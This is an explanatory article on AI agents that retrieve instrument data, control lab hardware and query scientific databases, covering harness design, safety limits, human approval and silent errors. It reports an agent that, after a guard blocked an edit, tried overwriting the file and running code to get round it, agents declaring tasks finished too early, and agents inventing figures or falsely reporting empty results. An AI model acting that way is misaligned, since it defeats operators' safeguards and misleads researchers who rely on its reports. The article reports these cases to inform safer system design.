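# AI agents in laboratory data workflows: retrieving instrument data, running analyses and catching silent errors

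## What does an AI agent do in a laboratory's data workflow?

An AI agent in a laboratory data workflow is a language model that fetches measurements, runs analyses on them and writes up the results by calling other software. A researcher usually starts it with a request in ordinary language. A spectrometer or a microscope produces tables of numbers or stacks of images, and somebody has to find the right ones, correct them, run the calculations, draw a figure and record the results. For decades researchers did this by hand in the instrument maker's software, or wrote small programs for it. Since 2023 some laboratories have given parts of the job to agents built on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude.

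A language model alone only produces text. *Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026), a paper on control software for X-ray experiments, describes an agent as a model that is given a set of tools, chooses which to call, observes the results, and repeats this until it has met the request. A tool is a function the model can call, such as "acquire an image" or "query this database". *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent for liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry, a technique that separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. This agent can load files, extract chromatograms, find peaks, inspect spectra, build tables, and run Python programs in a closed-off environment.

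The harness is the program around the model that makes all this happen. *Agent Harness Design* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the loop, the tools, context handling and guardrails among its parts. The model keeps no memory between calls, so at every turn the harness sends it the instructions, the tool descriptions and the record of everything done so far. The model responds with a tool request, and the harness runs the tool and adds the output to the record for the next turn. The model therefore never opens a file or moves a motor itself, and it can work only from what the tools return and the harness passes along. Many harnesses now find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for tools hosted on separate servers.

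### A protein measurement, step by step

Most analyses go through roughly the same stages: finding the data, retrieving them, cleaning and reducing them, fitting a curve or running a statistical test, plotting the results, and reporting them. When each step uses the previous step's output, the steps form an analysis chain.

A plate reader is an instrument that shines light through the small wells of a plastic plate and measures the absorbance *A* of each, a number that rises as the liquid lets less light through. Biochemists use it to measure protein, by adding a dye that changes colour when protein is present. To turn absorbance into concentration they fill some of the wells with standards, solutions whose protein concentration they already know. Suppose the standards give the straight line

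*A* = 0.020 + 0.0040*c*

where *c* is the concentration in micrograms per millilitre. A well with no protein reads 0.020, and each further microgram per millilitre adds 0.0040. The researcher has diluted one sample tenfold before putting it on the plate, and its well reads 0.420. Then

*c* = (0.420 − 0.020) / 0.0040 = 100 micrograms per millilitre in the well,

and 100 × 10 = 1,000 micrograms per millilitre in the original sample. The correct answer is 1,000.

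A researcher asks an agent for the protein concentration of that sample. The agent searches a folder or database for the plate's file and for the layout sheet, which lists the sample in each well and its dilution. It then retrieves the absorbance values. It might clean and reduce the data by dropping the empty wells and averaging repeated ones, so that each sample has one number. Next, it fits a line through the standards, solves for *c* and multiplies the result by ten. Finally, it plots the standards, the line and the sample's place on it, and reports the concentration with its unit and a sentence on the method.

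None of this is difficult, but the dilution factor is stored separately from the absorbance values, and a chain that leaves it out produces a result of 100 with an equally tidy graph. That would be a silent error, a term *Fail Loudly* (2026) uses for plausible but incorrect outputs with no explicit sign of failure. It is useful to include incomplete results presented as complete. The paper also reports an audit of DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that repeatedly verifies its own plans. Of 580 runs that scored zero on three sets of test problems, 405 had returned normal-looking wrong results. The audit covered only failed runs, so it gives no overall failure rate, but it suggests that when an agent fails, its output usually looks normal.

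*Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026) describes a real laboratory workflow similar to the protein example. One language model turned a written protocol into structured steps, and a second model checked them. A robotic platform then ran a Bradford assay, a standard dye test for protein, on batches of serum, with absorbance read at 595 nanometres against a standard curve. The models worked only on the instructions, although there were plans to feed the plate reader's measurements back to a model.

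An AI agent handled data from start to finish at the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, California, a synchrotron (a ring-shaped particle accelerator) that supplies X-rays to dozens of experiments at once. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments*, Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025) follow a single request through their system, the Accelerator Assistant. The request concerned the insertion devices, rows of magnets with an adjustable gap that shape the X-ray beam. The user asked the system to find the smallest and largest gap of every device over the last three days, scan each device between those limits and back while measuring the beam's vertical size, and plot size against gap.

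Finding the data was the most elaborate step. The control system has more than 230,000 channels, so part of the agent system searched a database of about 10,000 important ones to identify what the user meant by "ID gap" and "beam size". A small language model converted "last three days" into dates. The agent then retrieved the data with one call to the archive. It wrote and ran three Python scripts. The first computed the limits from the archived values, the second ran the scan with 30 gap settings and five readings at each, and the third drew the plot. An operator had to approve anything that changed a setting on the machine. The beam size was about the same whether the gap was opening or closing, as the physicists expected.

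The stages did not follow the usual order here because the agent analysed old data to decide what new data to take. Hellert and colleagues say the preparation took a few minutes, compared with several hours of scripting and debugging by hand. The measurement still took about an hour. This is one task, timed by the people who built the system, so the saving is better read as an example than as an average.

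### Agents and scripted pipelines

The established way to automate an analysis is a scripted pipeline, a program that runs the same steps in the same order every time. Researchers with large computations often run such pipelines under a workflow manager. *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026) names Pegasus, Nextflow, Snakemake and Galaxy. The user specifies the steps and which steps need the output of others, and the manager schedules the jobs, moves the data and recovers from crashes. Running a pipeline is now largely a solved problem, but users still write the specification mostly by hand. *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) points out that the specification typically has to be complete before the run begins.

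For the protein measurement, few alternatives improve on a script as long as the plates keep coming in the same format. The script processes every plate the same way, costs almost nothing to run, and can be read by a colleague. If somebody renames a column or dilutes half the samples twentyfold, a person has to edit it. Scripts can also produce silent errors. One with the wrong dilution factor will misreport every plate, but because the error is the same each time, a single correction fixes them all.

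An agent can read the new column name and carry on. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes systems that follow a path set by predefined code from agents, in which the model directs its own process. It recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. The insertion-device scan fits this description because it was complicated enough to need a program but too rare for anyone to have written one. However, agents cost more to run, and their errors can compound because a wrong choice early on affects every later step.

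The user also loses repeatability unless the system's design restores it. Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues (2026), in *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool*, tested this with photoluminescence data, which are spectra of the light a material gives off after a laser excites it. The task was to fit the emission peak at each laser power *P* and find the exponent *b* in *I* = *aP*<sup>*b*</sup>, which describes how the intensity *I* grows with power. They gave the same file and prompt four times each to three commercial assistants, which wrote their own analysis code, and to a system they had built, in which the model can only call a fixed routine.

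| System | Valid results | Exponent *b* over four runs | What changed or went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed routine called by a model | 4 of 4 | 1.025 each time | Nothing of substance |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 4 | 0.899 to 1.000 | Number of peaks and background correction changed between runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 4 | 1.001 to 1.025 | Fit window changed; wrong emission feature in most runs |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | About 0.24, from invalid fits | Missed a unit conversion every time |

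The four GPT-5.5 runs each gave a usable-looking answer, but the intensity of the main peak at the lowest power differed by 54.8% across them because the model had in effect chosen a new method each time. The comparison favours the fixed routine, which contained the researcher's own procedure, while the commercial assistants had only a general request. It also rests on one dataset, and a routine that gives the same number every time may still be wrong. However, a researcher who regenerates an answer and gets a different exponent has no obvious way to tell which one to keep, and a scripted pipeline does not create that problem.

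Many systems mix the two approaches. *AgentCount* (2026) describes a program for counting microbial colonies on agar plates, in which ordinary code computes the averages, standard deviations and significance tests. A language model only drafts the text around the finished numbers, and if the model is unavailable, the program produces the report without that text. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), at the Advanced Photon Source, a synchrotron near Chicago, give the model more to do. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, they recommend that it plan, explain and check the work while validated analysis software does the calculations.

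### From Coscientist to production use

*Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, April 2023) presented a system that combined several language models to design, plan and carry out chemistry experiments. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature* that December, described the system more fully under the name it became known by, Coscientist. Its planner was GPT-4 with four commands: search the web, run Python, consult documentation, and perform an experiment.

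In one test, Coscientist had to use a plate reader to work out which colour of liquid (red, yellow or blue) was in each of three wells. It prepared small samples, requested absorbance measurements, received the name of a file containing a spectrum for each well, and wrote code to find the wavelength of peak absorbance in each spectrum. It identified the colours correctly, but only after a person prompted it to think about how different colours absorb light. The authors called this a toy task, but it had the basic structure of an analysis chain because the system drew a conclusion from real instrument data.

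Later work tested such systems more broadly. *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) describes AILA, the Artificially Intelligent Lab Assistant, which the group built for a microscope that maps a surface by moving a fine tip across it. One agent operated the microscope and another analysed the images. The group wrote 100 tasks for the real instrument, and the best of four models, GPT-4o, succeeded on 65% of them. The paper appeared in October 2025, but the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the score is a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

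By then the large X-ray facilities had moved agents from trials to working machines. Hellert and colleagues, whose preprint came out in September 2025, describe their agent system as the first of its kind to run multi-stage experiments on a production synchrotron. The Lightfall software controlled real hardware at one experimental station of the same facility during a session on 19 May 2026, though Pandolfi and colleagues still described it as in testing that June. Du and colleagues, writing in September 2026, report that the Advanced Photon Source uses agents to control instruments, search logbooks and analyse data, while other parts are still under development.

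In one of their examples, some of the monitors that track the position of the particle beam kept dropping out. An agent went through two years of archived data, counted each monitor's failures, separated brief glitches from real faults and picked out the worst monitors for repair. A system expert checked the procedure, and the staff then stored it as instructions that anyone can have the agent repeat, which made the improvised analysis much more like a script.

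Ordinary laboratories have published less about their own use. Purdue University's *Accelerating scientific and drug discovery in an AI-powered lab*, an undated news page, describes a chemistry group whose members chat with an "agent manager" that passes work to a separate agent for each instrument, but it gives no accuracy figures. The study by Adamidis and colleagues gives more detail. Eleven researchers at their institute on Crete used the group's system over about six months. The main user, a doctoral student, had needed about two weeks to analyse one photoluminescence campaign by hand, repeating the same operations at 21 laser powers. The new routine takes minutes, and the exponent it calculates is within 0.02 of her manual result.

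Most of that saving probably comes from the routine, and a conventional script driving the same licensed software might have achieved much of it. The model lets her ask for the analysis in plain language. The harder part was finding out how she did the analysis. The developers asked her thirty questions, and seven of her answers contradicted the version they had already built, including those on the shape of the curve to fit and how good a fit had to be before she accepted it. She had refined these choices over four years and had never written them down.

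## How does an agent reach an instrument, and what limits it there?

A request for an image passes through several layers of software before a detector records anything. Most of these layers are older than language models and were built so that large X-ray facilities could run motors and detectors from a control room. An agent sends its requests through the same layers as other users, starting at the top. Its performance depends on which commands the laboratory makes available to it, and checks in the lower layers determine how much harm it can do.

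### From the model to the detector

At many X-ray facilities, the lowest shared layer is EPICS, the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System. EPICS gives each quantity on the machine a named channel, so a program can read a motor's position or request a new one the same way for every make of motor. A Python library called Ophyd groups the channels of each motor, shutter or detector into one object with a few standard commands. Bluesky, the layer above Ophyd, runs scan procedures called plans, such as moving through a series of positions and taking a reading at each. An agent adds three more layers above Bluesky.

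| Layer | Its part in taking an image |
|---|---|
| Model | Writes a request for the "acquire image" tool, with positions, step size and exposure time |
| Harness | Passes the request on, asks an operator first if the action needs approval, and returns the result to the model |
| Tool server (MCP) | Checks the values and turns the request into a Bluesky plan |
| Bluesky | Runs the steps of the plan in order, through Ophyd's device objects |
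| EPICS | Carries each command to its channel and reads back the new value |
| Hardware | Moves the motors, opens the shutter and exposes the detector |

Because the layers are separate, a facility can replace the upper ones without touching the lower ones. In their guidance from the Advanced Photon Source, Du and colleagues call this separation their most consistently beneficial decision. They have repeatedly changed models and harnesses without changing the instrument-control code. Dozens of experimental stations there also describe their devices and plans in a common template, so one tool server, BAIT MCP, can serve them all. The facility wants a central hub where any agent could find every tool server, but nobody has built it yet.

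### One call or many

A laboratory could give an agent a single tool for acquiring an image, or separate tools for moving each motor, opening the shutter, reading the detector and closing the shutter. Du and colleagues recommend the single tool. The model then chooses where to look and for how long, and tested code runs the steps in order. With separate tools, the model has to get the order right every time, and a sequence that stops halfway could leave the shutter open and an X-ray-sensitive sample exposed.

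The number of calls a task needs also limits an agent, because each call is another chance to make an error. If a model makes each call correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all six calls in a sequence right only 0.98<sup>6</sup> ≈ 89% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and an agent may notice one and repair it, so the actual success rate may differ.

In *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job*, Vriza, Prince and colleagues (2025) tested agents that write short control programs for two machines: the hard X-ray nanoprobe, which maps materials at very fine scale, and a robot that makes thin polymer films. On the nanoprobe, the agent could call a ready-made function that ran a whole two-dimensional scan. On the robot, the team removed the high-level routines and left only basic commands for the arm and its grippers.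 The better models could move a single vial, but all the models did much worse on longer tasks. Scores improved after people corrected the models and the system stored the corrections for reuse.

The team did not repeat the robot tasks with the high-level routines restored, so the low-level commands may not explain the whole drop. The tests also used older models, including GPT-4o and o3. By June 2026, an agent using a newer model could write the calibration programs for a quantum experiment, as described below. Repeatability and safety are now stronger reasons to use high-level tools than the limits of what a model can do.

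High-level tools also make the model's choices easier to check. Du and colleagues describe a later session at the nanoprobe in which a user looked at overview images of a patterned device and asked for a fine scan around the centre of a diagonal boundary. The agent fitted a line to the boundary, *y* = −2045 − 0.58*x*, took its centre to be near *x* = 1000, *y* = −2624, and made one call to the fine-scan tool. If it had misread the image, the error would have been in those two coordinates, which a scientist could compare with the image. Misreading is a realistic worry because Vriza and colleagues found that human feedback helped their models call functions correctly but did little to improve their reading of images.

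Low-level access is still useful for diagnosing faults and setting up equipment. Du and colleagues would keep it available for those jobs as an exception to the normal route.

### Images, long scans and old computers

Instruments produce images and arrays, but many model interfaces are designed for tools that return text. A tool can work around this by using base64 to encode a file as a long string of characters. But if the harness forwards that string as ordinary text, the model receives no picture, and the string takes up much of the model's input space. Du and colleagues recommend that the tool return either the path to a saved image or clearly labelled encoded data. The harness then attaches the image in a form the model can view. For numerical work, the tool should return the location of the data file and of the right array inside it, so that the agent's code can load the recorded values.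 This is much safer than having the model estimate an intensity from a picture.

Some scans take hours, and a simple harness would leave the user waiting until the tool finished. Many model interfaces also require a response to every tool call before the conversation can continue. The harness can instead return a provisional response with a job number and add the real result in a later message. If the connection fails in the meantime, the instrument may still have received the command. The harness should therefore check the status of the job before sending the command again, or the sample may get a second exposure.

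The computers that control instruments usually sit on an isolated network, so an agent running there needs a model it can reach from inside that network. The Advanced Photon Source can use a model service run by its parent laboratory, or models on its own machines. Hellert and colleagues, at the Advanced Light Source, run some models on a computer inside the control-room network and reach commercial ones through a gateway that their laboratory manages. A harness can also switch to a backup model when the first is unavailable. Du and colleagues want the user to see or approve that switch, which seems wise because the choice of model can greatly change an analysis.

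Some instrument libraries run only on a version of Python too old for an MCP server. The recommended solution is to split the tool server into a modern front end that handles MCP requests and a separate worker program that runs the old library. The worker executes one command at a time, even if several requests arrive together, because simultaneous commands to real equipment can have unpredictable results.

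### An autonomous scan at COSMIC-Scattering

The Lightfall session that Pandolfi and colleagues recorded at the COSMIC-Scattering station on 19 May 2026 began with a list of tools that the program had generated for the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Lightfall builds this list at startup from the commands of every registered display panel, device and scan plan, including the parameters each command accepts and their permitted ranges. The program's own windows use the same information. Developers can add tools by hand, but they do not have to describe every motor separately for the agent.

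A scientist typed a request for an autonomous scan of the current from a detector diode. The scan was to move two motors, one rotating and one translating, each between 0 and 5, with default settings for everything else. The agent first checked that Tsuchinoko, a separate program that plans adaptive scans, was running. It sent Tsuchinoko the detector, the two axes and their limits, then started a plan already registered in Lightfall.

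From that point Tsuchinoko chose the measurement positions without any input from the language model. By default, it began with ten scattered points and fitted a Gaussian process to the readings. This statistical model predicts the signal at every pair of motor positions (*x*, *y*) and gives a variance σ²(*x*, *y*) that measures how uncertain the prediction is. Tsuchinoko took the next reading where σ² was largest, updated the model and repeated the process. This rule spreads the readings over the whole area, which suits a first survey but not a search for the strongest signal.

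The agent replied with a summary of the detector, the axes and the main defaults, so the scientist could see settings the request had not specified. Lightfall then recorded the run's unique identifier and all tool calls in one timestamped logbook entry. The identifier points to the measurements in Tiled, the station's data catalogue, so a colleague can trace the data back to the request.

The session shows that the whole path works on real hardware, but Pandolfi and colleagues give no success rate for such requests. They describe an error from an earlier session on 4 May, when a scientist asked the agent to build a control panel for transferring samples into the main vacuum chamber. The agent had to match the scientist's names for the motors to the names in the software. It marked one match as uncertain, but it assigned "LL Z" to the wrong device without warning, and the scientist had to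 correct it. A generated tool list does not prevent such mistakes, because a command to the wrong motor can still be valid.

### Control from the instrument's own computer

Lightfall used a hosted model and several services shared across the facility, which many microscope laboratories cannot do. dos Reis and Dravid (2026), in *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills*, note that facilities often forbid outside connections from the instrument's computer, and that the manufacturer's programming interface may work only inside the manufacturer's software. Their design for electron microscopes therefore runs a small open-weight model, the harness and the MCP server on the instrument's computer. Where necessary, a small plug-in inside the manufacturer's software exchanges messages with the server, by default over a connection within the machine.

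Each tool has a schema that defines its arguments and their types, units and permitted ranges. For example, a stage tilt must be from −80° to 80°, and an exposure must last between 0.001 and 60 seconds. The server checks these conditions before it contacts the microscope software. In one test, the agent was instructed to tilt the stage to 95°. The model requested that tilt, and the server rejected the call with an error that identified the argument and the limit. The agent then reported the rejection and proposed a tilt within range. Because the server checks the number in the call, rewording the prompt cannot get an out-of-range value accepted.

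Lightfall also gives its model typed commands with ranges, but it generates them from the devices present. The schema-bound server has a fixed set of 30 tools for every microscope, and the agent first checks which functions the connected one supports. Generated commands adapt more easily to a station whose equipment keeps changing, but they are harder to test in advance than a fixed set.

The evidence for the two designs is very different. dos Reis and Dravid report tests only against a simulated microscope. The software passed all 120 of its tests. A small local model passed between 12 and 15 of another 15, and it failed when it put steps in the wrong order. They left out results from real instruments because of a pending patent application. They also avoid calling the range check a safety system, since it is the lowest of four layers in their design, below hardware interlocks, operator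 approval and facility policy.

### Limits outside the model

Du and colleagues advise treating an agent as a fallible operator. Important limits have to be in the hardware or in ordinary code, where they hold whatever the model does. An instruction in the prompt not to exceed a certain angle isn't enough, because the model may misread or misapply it.

| Limit | Where it belongs | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
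|---|---|---|---|
| Range check | Firmware, control system or tool code | Positions, speeds or exposures outside set bounds | A permitted value goes to the wrong motor |
| Interlock | Hardware or control system | Dangerous combinations of instrument states | The measurement is safe but useless |
| Exclusive lock | The closest point that all control programs share | Two users or programs changing the instrument at once | A program reaches the hardware by another route |
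| Rate limit | Control-system gateway or tool code | Floods of commands | Wrong commands arrive slowly |
| Read-only raw data | The computer's operating system | Agent code altering or deleting measurements | The agent analyses intact data wrongly |
| Human approval | Harness | Irreversible actions that nobody has reviewed | The reviewer misses the mistake |

The same guidance recommends a dedicated EPICS gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. The gateway would expose only a named set of channels, each read-only unless a particular task needs to write to it. These limits would apply to every harness and script on the agent's side, including any code the agent had just written.

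An incident from the May session at COSMIC-Scattering shows why a limit has to cover every route. The agent tried to rename a label on the new panel, and a guard blocked the edit. It then tried to overwrite the panel's program file and to run a Python command, and guards blocked those attempts too. It stopped and asked the scientist how to proceed only after these attempts had failed. The change was trivial, but an agent might respond the same way to a guard on a motor.

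Exclusive control of an instrument is hard to guarantee. BAIT MCP, the tool server at the Advanced Photon Source, sends its requests to a Bluesky queue that has a single slot for operations that change the instrument. While a scan occupies the slot, the agent can still read a temperature or a motor position, but the queue rejects any request to move something, which protects the scan whatever the model attempts. The queue cannot stop a person from moving a motor by hand, or another program from sending EPICS commands directly. A stronger lock would sit in the control system, record which program holds it, expire if that program crashes, and let an operator cancel it at any time. Operators must also be able to override the agent immediately, and the facility's existing protection systems still take precedence.

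BAIT MCP has no approval step of its own. Its developers left approval to the harness so that the operator sees all requests in one place. If the harness has no approval step either, the agent's commands take effect at once.

A particle accelerator cannot rely on separation between instruments, because every experiment depends on the same machine. Osprey, the software behind the Accelerator Assistant described earlier, was designed for this situation. The agent writes a complete plan before it calls any tool, and an operator can edit the plan or reject parts of it (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, *Osprey*, 2025). Analysis runs in a separate read-only mode. Only one of the paper's two examples, an insertion-device scan, ran on a real machine. The other is a wind-farm tutorial that uses invented data.

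The Advanced Photon Source has since adopted Osprey for its accelerator. In one case the beam was moving at 60 hertz, the frequency of the mains electricity. The agent triggered a fast recording of the magnets' power supplies and found one with a much stronger 60-hertz signal than its neighbours. Staff have scheduled that supply for inspection. Most of the agents' work is read-only. The software checks any change against a list of permitted channels, each with its own limits, and for now agents can change settings only as part of well-defined measurements. Osprey does not yet resolve conflicts between two agents trying to use the same equipment. Du and colleagues say this has caused no practical problems so far because write access is so narrow.

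### When should a person approve?

Facilities differ in which actions need human approval. The Accelerator Assistant requires an operator to approve every change, whereas Lightfall asks for confirmation only for high-stakes actions, such as moving a motor beyond a set distance or aborting a scan and resetting. Lightfall also blocks non-staff users from some commands. Pandolfi and colleagues say these controls are meant to reduce mistakes, and that protection from injury and damage is left to the hardware. They have not yet tested the rules against prompts designed to defeat them.

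An agent that has to ask about everything can't work through a long series of measurements by itself. Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, suggest that the user and the agent agree on goals and boundaries before a session. The agent can then vary settings freely within a safe range, but must stop before doing anything harmful or irreversible. One of their agents took a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer from an uncalibrated state to a frequency precision of about 1 hertz on real hardware. The researchers have not measured how much their rules contributed to that result.

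Approval is also less reliable when the reviewer doesn't fully understand the request. When an agent writes its own control program, an operator may have to read many lines of code to work out what the hardware will do. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) automate much of that review for an experiment on trapped ions, which are charged atoms held in a vacuum by electric fields and controlled with lasers.

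Their agent can write any program it likes but has no authority to run it. Every program goes first to a filter, which scans the text for forbidden commands and then runs the program on simulated devices. The simulation produces a list of all the operations that the real hardware would perform. The filter compares each value *v* with the lower and upper limits that the operator has set for that device, and approves the program only if

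lower limit ≤ *v* ≤ upper limit

for every operation on the list. If a device has no limits on file, the program goes to a person. An approved program receives a token, a digital permit that works once and only for that exact call. Some actions always need a token from a person, such as switching off the field that holds the ions, which would lose them all. The oven that supplies the atoms is out of reach altogether because the agent has no connection to it.

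The filter approved all 631 realistic calibration programs in a test set, but deliberate attacks exposed some gaps, which the group plans to close. The simulation also follows only one path through each program. Its simulated light detector always reports zero photons, so if a program's next step depends on the reading, the filter never checks what happens after a bright one. The system tries to reject such programs, and the calibrations in this experiment did not need them.

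The system ran on a working calcium-ion experiment at Duke University, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the model. A second installation, at the University of Maryland, tested the connection to live control hardware but had no ions in the trap. At Duke the agent wrote a five-stage set of calibration programs, and four of the stages needed no advice from the operator. It then corrected for magnetic noise from the mains, which was disturbing the ion's quantum state. The signal first collapsed after about 180 microseconds without the correction, while the state lasted 1,483 ± 73 microseconds with it. Timing each measurement to the mains cycle instead gave 1,497 ± 79 microseconds, and the agreement between the two methods is good evidence that the correction cancelled the noise.

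The agent needed repeated help to complete the task. It kept adjusting the same two settings after they had stopped making a difference, and several times it declared the job finished too early. When the researchers later asked the same model the main technical questions separately, it answered them correctly, so it seems to have had the knowledge but not applied it when needed. That conclusion is based on a single series of experiments.

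The operator also noticed that flaws in some curve fits would have made the ion's quantum state appear to last longer than it did. The filter could not have caught these flaws, because it checks only whether commands are safe for the hardware. Wang and colleagues note that a program can stay within every limit and still run a meaningless experiment.

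## What gets lost when an agent queries a scientific database?

Many analyses begin with data, such as protein sequences, crystal structures or gene-expression values, that other laboratories have deposited in a shared database. An agent reaches these data through several layers of software, much as it reaches an instrument. It calls a tool, and the tool's wrapper translates the call into a request to the database's application programming interface (API), the set of commands that programs use to read the database. The API returns the matching records. The wrapper then picks out certain fields, and the harness passes them to the model as text.

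Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, give a simple example. A query matches 10,000 records, the API returns the first 1,000, and the agent reports on them as if they were the full set. All the software has worked as designed and each record is genuine, but the agent's count is a tenth of the true one. Its averages are right only if the first 1,000 records resemble the other 9,000, which they may well not if the database lists its oldest entries first.

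### Search terms and filters

An agent can miss records by searching for the wrong term. In one of Singh and colleagues' tests, a user wanted clinical trials with "FDAAA 801 violations", meaning breaches of a US law on reporting trial results. The database files these under "FDAAA 801", but the agent searched for the whole phrase and got an empty list.

An API may also ignore a filter it doesn't recognize. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sent slightly altered requests to commercial APIs. One people-search service reported success every time, but it found 28,417 vice presidents at companies of a certain size when the request used the service's own term, "vp", and none when it used "vice_president". When the request gave the company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter.

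The team then gave ordinary search tasks to twelve models. One filter's description gave a single example of an accepted term, and in all 88 attempts the models chose a term that failed. Of the 94 conversations that ended with an empty result, the model wrongly told the user that nothing existed in 41% and invented a figure in 12%. Eleven times it tried another term first, without success. These were business databases, and the researchers are affiliated with the company whose gateway they used to access the data. But scientific tools can have the same fault. NewReleases' *github mims-harvard/ToolUniverse v1.2.6*, a copy of the release notes for a scientific toolkit, lists a fix for tools that handle US reports of drug side effects. Those tools had returned nothing, without warning, when a request contained an unknown parameter.

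### Missing pages

Most APIs send long results in pages. InterPro, a database of protein families, returns the first 20 entries of a list and a link to the next page. Clarity LIMS, a system laboratories use to track samples, has a limit of 500 results per request, according to Illumina's *Viewing Paginated List Resources*. UKHSA's public-health data service sends five results at a time by default, with a count and links to the next and previous pages.

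An agent can follow every page link and still miss most of the records. DataCite, which registers identifiers for research datasets, gives an example of a query that matches 36,409 records. At 1,000 records per page, the response lists a total of only ten pages, because page numbers work only for the first 10,000 records. An agent that read all ten would have 27% of the data and good reason to think it had everything. DataCite also lets users page through results with a cursor, which marks the position reached so far and has no such limit.

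An agent could detect the gap from the total in DataCite's response, if that total reached it. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine the source code of 418 lookup tools. Among the MCP and toolkit tools that limit their results, 40% (85 tools) gave no sign that more records existed. In 73 of those 85, the API supplied that information but the wrapper dropped it. MCP has no standard field for marking a tool's result as partial, so developers have to add their own.

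The harness can then shorten the result again. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studies an agent that diagnosed computer faults. Its harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results at a fixed number of characters, although the largest prompt filled less than 6% of the model's context window. Because the fields always came in the same order, the cut kept removing the same ones. Among the shortened results, one field reached the model in 4.7% of calls, and the field next to it in 99.3%.

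The effect on the answers is less clear. In a controlled test, the agent found the fault in 15 of 15 runs with the cut and 14 of 15 without it, but with the cut it needed 28% more tool calls because it had to find the evidence by another route. On a larger recording, where the cut removed the entire relevant list, the agent was right in none of five runs, compared with three of six when the harness delivered complete records. A scientific result that depends on one field late in a record, such as a quality flag, would resemble the second case.

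Models differ in how they respond to signs that more data exist. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) found no requests for a second page in the logs of one MCP service for coding agents. Zhao and colleagues got a better result from newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The task was to carry out an irreversible action, such as cancelling a reservation, when two records matched the user's description. When the search returned one record and a count of two, the newer models always opened the second record and never went ahead with the action. When it returned one record and no count, they went ahead in 93% to 100% of runs. Better models can follow up a warning about missing data, but only if the wrapper doesn't remove it.

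### The ToolUniverse audit

Singh and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of these losses in scientific databases. They used ToolUniverse, an open collection of wrappers that lets agents call databases, analysis packages and machine-learning models in a uniform way. Gao, Zhu and colleagues built it (*ToolUniverse*, 2025), and by July 2026 it contained more than 2,700 tools. Its developers require test cases and an expert's review before they accept a tool from outside.

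The auditors sampled 63 databases and other resources. For each one, a language model compared the website, the documentation, the API and the wrapper, and listed suspected faults. The auditors then ran queries designed to expose each fault, using an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small model. They ran four more queries if the first showed the fault, and two more if it didn't. For 15 resources, two auditors checked the outcomes by hand, repeating the calls through both the API and the agent. They confirmed a silent failure in 91 of the 198 test cases for these resources.

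They placed 52 of the failures at the API and 25 in the wrapper, and could not place three. That leaves 11 for the resources themselves and the agent's reading of the results. Their classification has seven locations:

| Location | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | The data are ambiguous or lack a distinction | ChIP-Atlas files a modified form of the protein SMAD3 under plain SMAD3 |
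| API, complete gap | The website has a function that the API lacks | KEGG's tools for mapping data onto biological pathways |
| API, partial gap | The API omits some fields or filters | BiGG Models returns no organism for the model iRC1080, although its website shows one |
| Wrapper, complete gap | No wrapper exposes something the API offers | Database-wide statistics in AMPSphere, a collection of antimicrobial peptides |
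| Wrapper, partial gap | The wrapper drops some of what the API returns | Completeness and contamination scores for genomes in BV-BRC |
| Agent, usability | The agent cannot use a valid result | None confirmed, though some results nearly filled the model's input space |
| Agent, interpretation | The agent misreads a valid result | The meaning of a score in ChIP-Atlas |

Missing data or fields were the most common problem, with 38 occurrences, followed by problems with search, filtering or ranking, with 20. EMDB, an archive of molecular structures from electron microscopy, is a real case of the 1,000-record example. It has more than 61,000 entries, but a search returns at most 1,000. An agent that treats the results as the whole archive may be describing less than 2% of it.

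Other losses leave every record in place but change its meaning. CIViC, a database on the genetics of cancer, separates individual pieces of evidence from assertions, which combine several pieces into a clinical judgement. The auditors found that this distinction could be lost before the data reached the agent, which might then cite a single study as if it were a clinical judgement. Expression Atlas returned gene-expression values without specifying which of two common units they were in.

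ChIP-Atlas, which collects experiments on where proteins bind to DNA, gives each binding site a score

*S* = −10 log<sub>10</sub> *q*

where *q* is the estimated false-discovery rate, roughly the share of sites at least this strong that would be false. A score of 20 means *q* = 0.01, and a score of 500 means *q* = 10<sup>−50</sup>. The agent took a score of 500 for a raw count. It had received the right number, but not the definition it needed to interpret it.

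The agent also misread a rule in KEGG, a database of biological pathways. KEGG writes a pathway as a series of steps, with alternative genes for each step separated by commas. In a simplified pathway (A,B) (C,D), an organism needs A or B, and also C or D. The agent understood that A could replace B, but concluded that a missing gene within a group never mattered. But an organism with neither C nor D cannot complete the second step.

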